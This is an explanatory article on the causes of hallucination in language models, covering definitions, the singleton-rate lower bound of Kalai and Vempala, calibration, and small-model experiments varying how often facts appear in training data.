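# Why language models state falsehoods: statistical and other causes of hallucination

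## What hallucination means and what counts as a cause

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. For example, the model may give a wrong date of birth, describe a court case that never took place, or cite an article nobody published. Relying on a hallucination can be costly. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that contained invented cases.

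Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a smaller example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and all were wrong.

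### How a model comes to write a statement

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they take a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training can change) until the model gives high probability to text of that kind. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability in light of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole document is the product of these:

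P(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₘ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". The model that pretraining produces is called the base model. To generate text, it picks a next token according to its probabilities, adds the token to the text and repeats.

Predicting text and writing true text are different tasks, although a language model uses the same probabilities for both. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a model writes the whole sentence by choosing likely words for who ate what, where, when and why, the result will nearly always be false.

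Most people never use a base model. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples, human preferences or rewards, often partly to reduce hallucinations. A user then supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to.

In statistics, a predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. The standard example, which Kalai and Vempala take from a 1982 paper by Dawid, is a weather forecaster for whom it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A predictor can be calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

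Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to claims instead of tokens, because many different wordings can express one fact. Roughly, if a model produces each claim in a group with probability z, then each of those claims should make up, on average, a share z of natural text. This condition does not require the claims to be true, so a calibrated model may spread its probability over many dates for one birthday, all but one of them wrong.

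### What counts as a hallucination

The word "plausible" in the definition excludes nonsense and limits hallucinations to errors a reader could believe. As Kalai and Vempala point out, older models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated token by token. Hallucination was not a major problem for them because they mostly wrote gibberish. Similarly, a misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination.

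Fiction is harder to exclude. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish it from hallucination by intention, since creative output is deliberate and hallucination is not. It seems better to ask which world a statement is about. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, require anyone who measures hallucination to specify a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world the model can observe, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world.

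In their example, a user tells the model that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. If the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a researcher who studies summaries may count that as a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher who studies general knowledge may count it as correct. A sensible default is to judge answers against the actual world unless the prompt sets up another one. The same sentences about an invented detective would then be hallucinations in a biography but not in a story the user requested.

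The definition of hallucination covers only the output, so it applies whether or not the model, like a liar, believes something other than what it says. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which a model's internal state or its answers to further questions helped to reveal that a statement was false, so some hallucinations may have something in common with lies. Liu and colleagues would exclude what they call incentive errors, where a model is uncertain but training has pushed it towards a confident answer. That exclusion is defensible but unsuited to a study of causes, because the incentive is one of the things to be explained and a person who reads a false date cannot tell an incentive error from a mistaken belief.

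In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) narrow the term differently, comparing a model's output with its training data and prompt rather than with the world. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and after the 2024 Paris Games a user asks where the most recent Summer Olympics were held. If the model answers Tokyo, they call this a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer matches the training data. Their definition avoids arguments about contested truths, but it also rules out false and outdated training text as causes of hallucination. The broader sense, falsehood about the world, is therefore more useful here.

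### Two distinctions among false statements

A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the world outside the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. This error is intrinsic because the prompt contains the word, which has only one D. The invented birthdays are extrinsic hallucinations.

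Papers define "extrinsic" hallucination differently. In earlier work on summaries, it meant a statement that the source document neither supports nor contradicts, and such a statement could be true. Bang and colleagues use it for output inconsistent with the training data. Rates of extrinsic hallucination are not comparable between papers that use different definitions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes more generally that the definition chosen directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

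This distinction rules out some explanations. When the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, a missing fact cannot be the cause. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why models must contradict a document in the prompt, because if a program can check the output against the document, it can discard the outputs that fail.

The other distinction is between systematic and arbitrary facts. A systematic fact follows from a rule, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120523 even if that comparison appears nowhere in the training text. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, cannot be worked out from other facts. If the training text did not contain the birthday, the model has 365 dates to choose from, and 364 of them are wrong. Kalai and Vempala note that some researchers prefer to call mistakes about systematic facts "reasoning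 errors". But a wrong sum that looks right is still a plausible falsehood, so it also counts as a hallucination, with a different explanation.

### What counts as a cause

A condition is a cause of hallucination if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change how often a language model makes false statements. A cause need not produce a false statement every time.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of tests around this kind of controlled change. In one part, a model answers questions about a small game world of rooms, doors and objects, and the program that runs the game determines the correct answers. The model can receive the same game state as a written list of objects or as a map drawn in typed characters. GPT-5.4-mini gave false answers 15.4% of the time with the list and 29.0% with the map. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.8% and 5.1%. The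 format is therefore a cause in the sense just given, though it had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the stronger model.

Other figures from the same tests are less informative about what causes the errors. GPT-5.5 erred on 0.4% of questions that asked it to read something off the current scene and on 25.3% of questions about causes and effects, including what would happen after a given action. Errors are concentrated in the second set, but the two sets differ in several ways, so the gap does not isolate the cause.

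Many conditions are much harder to vary than a prompt's layout. Nobody outside the developer can change how often a fact appeared in a commercial model's pretraining text, and the developer would have to retrain the model to see the effect. Researchers instead train small models of their own, compare common facts with rare ones, and use mathematics.

Several causes can act together in one answer, as may have happened when DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as "15 June". The birthday may be rare in the training text or absent from it, and because it is an arbitrary fact, the model could not have inferred it from the rest of the text. The prompt asked for a date in a fixed format, although it also told the model to answer only if it knew. Post-training may also have made the model more likely to give a date than to admit ignorance. The model would probably have answered correctly if the birthday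 had appeared in thousands of training documents, and it would not have given a false date if post-training had favoured "I don't know" in such cases. Nobody has tested these variations on this answer, so these are only candidate causes. But when a false answer needs two conditions, removing either one prevents it entirely, so the blame cannot in general be divided into percentages that sum to 100.

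The missing birthday is the source of the error because it leaves the model with nothing better than a guess. The failure to abstain, meaning to say "I don't know" or otherwise decline to assert an answer, explains why the guess reaches the user. Kalai and colleagues also separate these two kinds of cause, attributing the origin of many errors to pretraining and their persistence partly to tests that reward guessing. Because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the same paper, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable.

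Abstention does not correct the underlying error, however. Liu and colleagues describe a program that operates a web page while its internal representation of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the program reports that it is unsure how to proceed, it has stated nothing false, but the form is still not sent.

### Two ways of sorting the causes

Published surveys mostly sort causes by the stage of development at which they arise. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, name ten causes: three in the data (such as conflicting statements), three in training (such as fine-tuning on too narrow a set of examples) and four in inference, when the finished model answers prompts. Alansari and Luqman use six stages, including separate ones for the model's architecture and its evaluation. Sorting causes by stage helps developers see where to intervene.

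The list of causes is weaker as an explanation. A question about an obscure person could fall under inadequate data or under a prompt that goes beyond the training data, and Lamba and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Listing a practice as a cause also doesn't settle whether it increases or reduces hallucination. Lamba and colleagues say that low-temperature sampling, a setting that makes the model favour its most probable tokens, increases hallucination. Alansari and Luqman blame randomness in the choice of tokens and write that always favouring the probable ones minimises the risk. Both can be right about different questions, because reducing randomness makes the model more likely to give its most probable answer, whether that answer is true or false.

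The alternative is to start with an ideal case where theory gives a definite result and ask which assumption fails in practice. In Kalai and Vempala's ideal case, every training statement is true, each document carries at most one fact, the facts are arbitrary, and there is no prompt. Even then, a calibrated base model must hallucinate at a rate close to the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai explained in a lecture at MIT in March 2026 that this result, because it assumes clean data, shows errors in the training text are not the only source of hallucination (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*).

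Each departure from the ideal case then adds another possible cause. Real documents mix several claims, facts imply or exclude one another, and training text contains falsehoods. Models can store only a limited number of facts, some answers need computation, and prompts can mislead. Ordering the causes this way shows which errors would remain if everything else were perfect, and where a proof stops applying. The order is less useful to an engineer with a faulty product, and some items in the surveys, such as how a model encodes word position, don't fit naturally into it.

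### Three grades of theoretical support

Theory supports some of these causes much better than others, and three grades are enough to keep track.

- Proved under stated assumptions. The singleton-rate result belongs here: it gives a minimum rate of hallucination, and anyone who disputes it for a real model has to say which assumption that model violates.
- Modelled formally, but without a usable rate for real systems. Kalai and colleagues cite work of this kind on a trade-off: for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. How often a given chatbot will err does not follow.
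- Known only from experiment. The effect of the typed map in *HalluWorld* is an example. The measurements are clear enough, but no theorem predicts their size.

The grades describe the state of the theory, not the importance of a cause. Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why models must produce them, because the title of a published work usually appears in many places. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, which their theorem does not cover.

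## Facts that appear once: the statistical lower bound

The singleton-rate theorem builds on a sampling question that predates language models. Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and three other people have one statement each. How likely is the next birthday statement from the same source to be about someone the text hasn't mentioned?

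In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the probability that the next fact is new, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements. In the example, that is 3/10, or 30%. Dividing by the number of people instead of the number of statements would wrongly give 3/5, or 60%.

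### Why singletons measure what is missing

A short calculation shows why the estimate works. If a fact makes up a share p of the source's statements, it is absent from a sample of n independently drawn statements with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so after division by n it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected singleton rate. These contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare fact, and very common facts add almost nothing to either total. Summed over all facts, the expected singleton rate exceeds the expected missing mass by at most 1/n, however the frequencies are distributed.

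The singleton rate in any one sample can still differ from the missing mass by chance. Kalai and colleagues bound this gap using a result from McAllester and Ortiz (2003). For a sample of n statements, the gap is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n) with probability at least 1 − γ. With a million statements and γ = 0.01, counting singletons therefore gives an estimate of the missing mass to within about 0.6 percentage points, even if we don't know how many facts exist or how common each one is.

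The theorem concerns facts missing from the training text. Singletons, the facts that appear there once, only indicate how many are missing. A model could therefore reproduce every singleton correctly and still hallucinate at the singleton rate.

### Generative calibration

Good–Turing describes the source of the text. The calibration of claims, which Kalai and Vempala call generative calibration, connects it to the model. Let p(y) be the share of the source's statements that make claim y, and let g(y) be the probability that the model produces y. Sort the claims into groups so that the claims in any group B have the same g(y). The model is calibrated if, for every claim y in every group B,

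g(y) = p(B)/|B|

where p(B) is the share of the source's statements that fall in the group and |B| is the number of claims in it. For example, a model may give each of 1,000 claims a probability of 0.0001, or 10% in total. It is calibrated on this group if the 1,000 claims together make up 10% of the source, even if only three of them are true and account for the whole 10%.

Miscalibration measures the distance from this ideal. It is half the sum, over all claims, of the absolute difference between g(y) and p(B)/|B|, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Claims rarely have exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala sort claims with similar probabilities into a fixed number of groups, each with roughly the same share of the model's output.

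A model that gives every possible claim the same probability satisfies this definition, but a model that avoids hallucination by repeating only what it has seen may not. For example, a program that copies out a random training document never states a falsehood if the documents are all true. But if half of the source's statements concern facts absent from the training text, the program gives that half zero probability, so its miscalibration is about 0.5.

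Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument for why a base model should meet a still weaker calibration condition. For a given threshold, the model should assign probabilities above it to its own answers about as often as to the source's answers. If the two frequencies differ, multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by a common factor and rescaling so that everything sums to 1 would improve the model's predictions. Pretraining adjusts the model to improve its predictions, so a model flexible enough to make this change should end up with little miscalibration of this kind.

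Some direct evidence also comes from OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. But answering multiple-choice questions is very different from generating claims freely. Kalai and Vempala concede that generative calibration is computationally intractable to evaluate for many models, because it requires adding up the probabilities of every wording of a claim.

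### The 2024 theorem

Kalai and Vempala prove that, under their premises, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- The hallucination rate is the probability that the model, writing without a prompt, produces a false claim of the kind in question.
- n is the number of training documents, each drawn independently from the source.
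- s expresses how rare truth is among plausible claims. There are at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood, so a large s means that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, because of an unusual set of facts or an unlucky training sample. Anyone applying the theorem can choose δ, and a smaller value gives a safer but lower floor.

The proof relies on reversing the order of events. In reality, the facts exist before the training text. But the model depends only on the training text, so we can equally well imagine that the text and the model come first and chance then decides which unseen claims are true. The argument has five steps.

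1. By Good–Turing, claims absent from the training text make up nearly as large a share of the source as the singleton rate. The shortfall is at most √(6 ln(6/δ)/n), except with probability δ/3.
2. Calibration concerns group averages, and averaging can shift some probability from unseen claims to seen ones in the same group. The expected loss is at most e^(−s), because seen claims are so few beside unseen ones.
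3. The model's probabilities differ from these averages by no more than its miscalibration. Subtracting the miscalibration therefore gives a minimum for how often the model produces unseen claims.
4. An unseen claim may happen to be true. Since nothing in the training text indicates which ones are, the model's expected probability of producing a true one is also at most e^(−s).
5. The expected losses from averaging and from lucky guesses come to at most 2e^(−s). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into a loss of at most 3e^(−s)/δ, except with probability 2δ/3.

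The remaining probability is that of unseen, false claims. The argument does not depend on the model's architecture, its size, or its token-by-token generation. Training a larger model on the same text therefore can't lower this bound unless it also makes the model less calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala extend the result to several kinds of fact at once, with a separate floor for each kind. With k kinds, the last two terms become 3ke^(−s)/δ and √(6 ln(6k/δ)/n), which lowers each floor only slightly. One model could then have a high floor for what strangers ate for lunch and a floor near zero for capital cities.

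### A worked case

Suppose there are a million training documents and the singleton rate is 0.5. There is one fact per million falsehoods, so e^(−s) = 0.000001. Let δ = 0.01, for a bound that holds with 99% probability, and let miscalibration be 0.1. Then 3e^(−s)/δ is 0.0003 and √(6 ln(600)/1,000,000) is about 0.0062, which gives

0.5 − 0.1 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.39

At least 39% of what the model generates about facts of this kind will be false. This lower bound is below 50% almost entirely because of miscalibration. If post-training raised miscalibration to 0.5, the lower bound would disappear, although the model might still hallucinate.

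The bound is much weaker when there are fewer plausible falsehoods. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so e^(−s) is 1/364, and with δ = 0.01 the term 3e^(−s)/δ is 0.82. That is larger than the singleton rate in the example, so the lower bound is negative and uninformative. Raising δ to 0.1, which accepts a 10% chance that the bound fails, reduces the term to 0.08 and raises the bound to about 31%. The bound is most informative for claims with many independent details, such as who ate what, where and when, because each detail multiplies the number of false combinations.

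### Adding prompts and "I don't know"

People usually ask chatbots questions, and a chatbot can decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues prove a second version of the bound in which the training data are pairs of prompts and responses. Each prompt, such as a question about one person's birthday, has a single correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other prompt. Each training response is the correct answer with some probability and otherwise "I don't know". A singleton is now a prompt that appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, not counting any times it appears with "I don't know".

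For birthdays in a fixed format, with 364 wrong answers per person, any learning algorithm satisfies the following with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples, and miscalibration here is the weaker, single-threshold kind. The paper writes it as δ, which stood for the chance of failure in the 2024 paper. For other questions, the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt replaces 364. If there is only one, as in a true-or-false test, the term containing it equals 2, so the bound is useless.

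As before, the proof can treat the birthdays of people missing from the training data as chosen at random after training, because the algorithm's output cannot depend on them. The rest follows from a general result that relates generating valid statements to classifying statements as valid or not.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with birthdays: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one expects base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formula supports this only approximately, and only when the number of training examples, N, is large. With a singleton rate of 20%, no miscalibration and 100 million training examples, the sample-size term is about 0.015 and the floor is 18%. With one million examples, the term is about 0.118 and the floor falls to about 8%. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number. The percentage is a share of questions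 rather than people, and it assumes that users ask about each person as often as questions about that person appear in the training data, so a celebrity counts for more than a stranger.

For birthdays, the two theorems have opposite weaknesses, as the sizes of their correction terms show. Both columns are for 99% probability.

| What the bound subtracts | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| For the ratio of facts to falsehoods | 0.82 | 0.005 |
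| For sample size, at 1 million | 0.006 | 0.118 |
| For sample size, at 100 million | 0.0006 | 0.015 |

The 2025 bound is tighter for birthdays, despite its larger sample-size term. For claims with millions of false alternatives, the 2024 bound is tighter because its first correction is almost zero.

### The matching upper bound

Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that hallucinates no more than roughly what their lower bound requires. The model assigns the unseen claims a total probability equal to the singleton rate and the seen claims the rest, spread evenly within each group. Its hallucination rate cannot exceed the singleton rate. With probability 1 − δ, its miscalibration is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), or about 0.007 for a million documents and δ = 0.01. Kalai and Vempala describe the algorithm as neither efficient nor a good language model, but its existence shows that no substantially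 higher lower bound can apply to every calibrated model.

The 2025 version has a more natural counterpart. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. For an unseen person it abstains as often as the source would, and otherwise names one of the 365 dates at random. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most

singleton rate × 364/365 + 13/√N

The factor 364/365 allows for lucky guesses. At a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, this upper bound is about 20.1%, close to the lower bound of 18%. At one million examples, the upper bound is 21.2% and the lower bound is only about 8%. For this algorithm, most of that gap comes from looseness in the proof, because its actual error rate would be between about 19% and 21%. The theorem doesn't settle whether another calibrated model could get close to 8%.

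Requiring calibration at every threshold, rather than at just one, would not raise the lower bound on errors above the singleton rate either. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, contains the same bounds and a proof that the memorising algorithm is calibrated at every threshold.

These upper bounds describe the best case. A real model can do much worse than the memorising algorithm if it fails to reproduce facts from its training data or attributes one person's details to another.

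### The premises

The 2024 theorem has six main premises, and its authors do not defend them all equally.

| Premise | The authors' position |
|---|---|
| The training text contains no false statements | Removable without changing the result |
| Each document carries at most one claim | Generalisable with more notation, but a possible limit in practice |
| Falsehoods far outnumber facts | Reasonable for many kinds of claim |
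| Regularity: no unseen claim is much likelier than the rest | Partly relaxed, and conceded as a limit |
| The world does not change, and documents are independent draws from it | Unrealistic, but useful as an ideal case |
| The model is calibrated | Any miscalibration lowers the floor |

The assumption that the training data contains no errors is the easiest to drop. The proof's error count includes only claims that are absent from the training text, so any falsehoods the model copies from that text add to the count.

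Regularity requires that, after reading the training text, one has no reason to think any unseen claim is more likely to be true, or more frequent in the source, than any other. Some facts can still be much more common than others. Kalai and Vempala describe a world that satisfies regularity, in which chance first picks which claims are true and then assigns them very unequal frequencies in random order.

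In the relaxed version, an unseen claim can be up to r times as likely as the average unseen claim, and the term 3e^(−s)/δ grows to 3re^(−s)/δ. In the worked case, r = 100 would raise that term from 0.0003 to 0.03, which hardly changes the floor. With r = 1,000, the term would be 0.3 and the floor would drop from 39% to about 9%. Kalai and Vempala accept that regularity may fail for facts with a mildly systematic component, such as what someone with predictable habits eats for lunch.

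Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that regularity and the scarcity of facts together limit the expected probability of an unseen truth to roughly e^(−s). Under the theorem's premises, then, a model can hardly ever state something both new and true. That seems too pessimistic for chemistry or biology, where known facts make some guesses better than others.

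Kalai and colleagues argue that error rates should be higher in realistic conditions than in the ideal case, such as when training data contain mistakes, when a fact has several wordings, and when users' prompts differ from those in training. If every departure from the ideal case raised the error rate, the lower bound would also hold in practice. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some features of the real world might lower the error rate. For example, a model might be less likely to hallucinate when documents contain several facts, in which case their bounds would not apply. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the one-claim premise can be generalised. More notation can describe documents with sets of claims, but the theorem would still need a proof that the extra claims provide no information about the unseen ones.

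### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on models small enough to examine completely. They took 20,000 film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and treated every other combination as false. To vary the singleton rate, they copied each record a different number of times, according to a chosen probability distribution, and drew 5,000 training records from the enlarged set. They then trained a bigram model, which picks each item based only on the item before it, and had it generate 5,000 records.

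With a Pareto distribution, in which a few records have very many copies, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 45% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%. A Zipf distribution, which is similarly lopsided, gave similar results. With a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90% whatever the settings, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker. A Poisson distribution gave results similar to the Gaussian's.

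These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test the exact size of its bound. A hallucination rate of 45% is well below a singleton rate of 80%. For 5,000 records and δ = 0.01, the sample-size term is about 0.09, so the bound holds at this point only if miscalibration was at least about 0.26. Miao and Kearns say they treat the bound as an approximation, and they mainly establish the direction of the effect.

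The bigram model also makes errors that don't come from missing facts. It chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can give one science-fiction film the year of another even when both records appear many times in the training data. When a few records dominate that data, both these mix-ups and the singleton rate fall, so some of the correlation may come from the model's short context. Miao and Kearns report that models that use more of the preceding text generally hallucinate less, other things being equal, though the overall pattern remains.

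Their experiment on miscalibration isolates its effect better, because the singleton rate stays fixed. They counted some of a trained bigram model's training records a second time, starting with 312 of the 5,000, which made the model overconfident about those records. Miscalibration rose sharply after the first 312 and stayed high as they added more. It then returned to its starting level as they neared double-counting the whole training set, because doubling every record leaves the proportions unchanged. Hallucination fell by up to 50% as miscalibration rose, and the reduction was largest where the singleton rate was high.

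Miao and Kearns suggest that developers, who usually remove duplicates from training text, might deliberately put some back. The idea deserves testing on larger models, but its benefit is probably limited. Duplicating chosen records makes a model repeat them more often, which lowers the share of false output without teaching the model any new facts.

They also tested Gemini, a large commercial model from Google, by placing over 1,000 invented statements in its prompt instead of training it on them. Each statement was about two parties who met on a numbered day to discuss a secret message from a cave. The names, cities and messages were random, so Gemini could not have learned them in pretraining. Over 100 rounds, its hallucination rate rose as the singleton rate went from 10% to 90% under the Pareto distribution. Under the Gaussian distribution, with singleton rates again confined to 70–90%,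 they found no relationship. The Pareto result shows that the pattern is not limited to bigram models. However, reading statements in a prompt differs from pretraining on them, and the theorem does not cover it.

Uzunoglu and colleagues used a setup closer to ordinary training. They fine-tuned openly available models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties and structure. Their training sets had singleton rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. A singleton here is a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appears once in the training set, which is not strictly the same as a single fact.

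In tests of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, a higher singleton rate produced more false formulas and also more correct new ones. False formulas increased even for materials in the training set. The model had already seen the right answers for those materials, so missing facts cannot explain the increase. More likely, one pass over the data left many of the rarer examples poorly learned.

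The pattern changed for materials that entered the database about ten months later. At every singleton rate, 98–99% of the formulas the model proposed were absent from its training data, so this share could hardly rise. A higher singleton rate shifted the output from false formulas towards correct ones. The share of materials that the model identified within sixteen attempts rose from 21.3% at a singleton rate of zero to 27.8% at 100%. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift, since the later materials contain a different mix of elements. Good–Turing estimates how much of the source is missing from the training data, so it does not predict results for questions drawn from other sources.

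### Singleton rates in real text

All of these experiments set the singleton rate by design, and the theoretical papers do not measure it in natural text. The 20% figure for birthdays is hypothetical, as is Kalai and Vempala's example in which half of all posts about people's lunches describe a meal mentioned nowhere else. Calculating the lower bound for a commercial model would require a count of the facts that appear once in its training text and an estimate of its miscalibration.

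Kalai and Vempala give reasons to expect many singletons, even in a corpus that covers much of the web. Public meeting notes and similar documents are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats, though most facts that come to mind are well known. In many collections whose frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about constant as the collection grows. If facts behave like this, gathering more text will not reduce the share of singletons much.

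Counting singletons, the facts that appear once, would be difficult. A program would have to detect that an obituary and a school newsletter give the same birthday in different words, and somebody would have to decide which statements belong to the same kind of fact. Developers also remove duplicates before training, which can turn a fact that appeared five times into a singleton. The remaining documents are no longer independent draws from the original source, so the Good–Turing guarantee does not directly apply to a count made on the cleaned text.

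## General theorems about error: what they prove and assume

The singleton-rate theorems cover only arbitrary facts, so they don't explain a wrong sum or a misread word. Other theorems cover errors of every kind, and surveys and journalists often cite one of them as proof that nobody can eliminate hallucination. These theorems rest on very different assumptions, and most give no error rate.

### Judging statements and generating them

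Kalai and colleagues derive their 2025 singleton bound from a more general theorem that connects generating valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. They call the second task the Is-It-Valid problem. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do both, and the theorem shows that a model that judges badly must generate errors unless it is miscalibrated.

To set up the judging task, divide all the plausible statements of some kind into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the test items come from the source of the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random. The model acts as a judge by comparing the probability it gives a statement with a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. It accepts a statement above the threshold and rejects the rest.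 The theorem then states:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / errors) − miscalibration

The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model misjudges. Miscalibration, measured here at a single threshold, is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the source's statements that fall above that threshold.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Suppose there are E possible errors. An error above the threshold makes up more than 1/E of the model's output but only 1/(2E) of the test, so its share of the output is more than twice its share of the test. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. A calibrated model puts as much of its output below the threshold as the source does. Valid statements can make up very little of that output, because there are few of them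 and each gets at most 1/E, so the rest must be errors.

For example, suppose a club has four members and each member's birthday appears equally often in the source. There are then 4 valid statements and 4 × 364 = 1,456 errors, so the threshold is 1/1,456. The training text gives the birthdays of Ann and Ben but not those of Cara and Dev. Suppose the model produces each known birthday a quarter of the time and spreads the remaining half evenly over the 730 possible statements about Cara and Dev. Each of these statements has a probability of 1/1,460, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, correctly for the 728 false ones and incorrectly for the two true ones.

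Those two statements make up half of the source's output, and therefore a quarter of the test. Miscalibration is zero, because half of the model's output and half of the source's are above the threshold. The bound is 2 × 0.25 − 4/1,456, or 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.5 × 728/730, or 49.9%.

| Model | Misclassification | Miscalibration | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
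| Knows Ann and Ben, guesses about Cara and Dev | 25% | 0 | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Repeats Ann's and Ben's birthdays only | 25% | 0.5 | none | 0% |
| Gives all 1,460 statements equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The bound is nearly exact for both models that guess, but for other models it can be much too low. The errors in the test are random, so each one has very little effect on the misclassification rate. If a model put 10% of its output on one popular but false birthday, the judge's mistake about that date would add only 1/2,912 to that rate. A good score on the test therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

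The version with prompts has the same form. The threshold is 1 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and the ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by that same smallest number. This version also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in training, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic.

This bound, like the singleton bound that follows from it, is useless for true-or-false questions, so Kalai and colleagues prove another for questions with C options, exactly one of them correct, and no option to abstain. For some choice of threshold, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the misclassification rate. With two options, the error rate is at least the misclassification rate. The new bound has no miscalibration term, so it holds even if the model is overconfident.

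### What the miscalibration term measures

The rescaling argument for why miscalibration should be small after pretraining can be made exact. Pretraining minimises a quantity called the loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to text from the source. Let s be the factor that multiplies the above-threshold probabilities. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

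(model's share above the threshold) − (source's share above the threshold)

Miscalibration is the size of this slope, so it should be near zero for a flexible model whose training gets close to a minimum. That is plausible for large base models but not guaranteed. The argument does not apply once post-training replaces this loss with a different objective.

This test of calibration is very lax, since it compares only two totals, and even the last model in the table passes it perfectly. The laxness makes the theorem stronger, because a model can avoid the bound only if it fails this easy test. But it also means that we can learn almost nothing from low miscalibration about how far to trust the model's confidence in a particular answer.

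Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could estimate miscalibration by sampling training text and model output and comparing how often samples from each fall above the threshold. This is easy for birthdays in a fixed format, but for biographies the auditor would first have to decide how many plausible false ones exist, because that number sets the threshold.

### Causes inside and outside the reduction

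The theorem turns a misclassification rate into an error rate, but the misclassification rate has to be established separately. Kalai and colleagues do this for three cases: arbitrary facts missing from the training data, which leads to the singleton bound; models that cannot represent the difference between right and wrong answers; and problems that no efficient program can solve.

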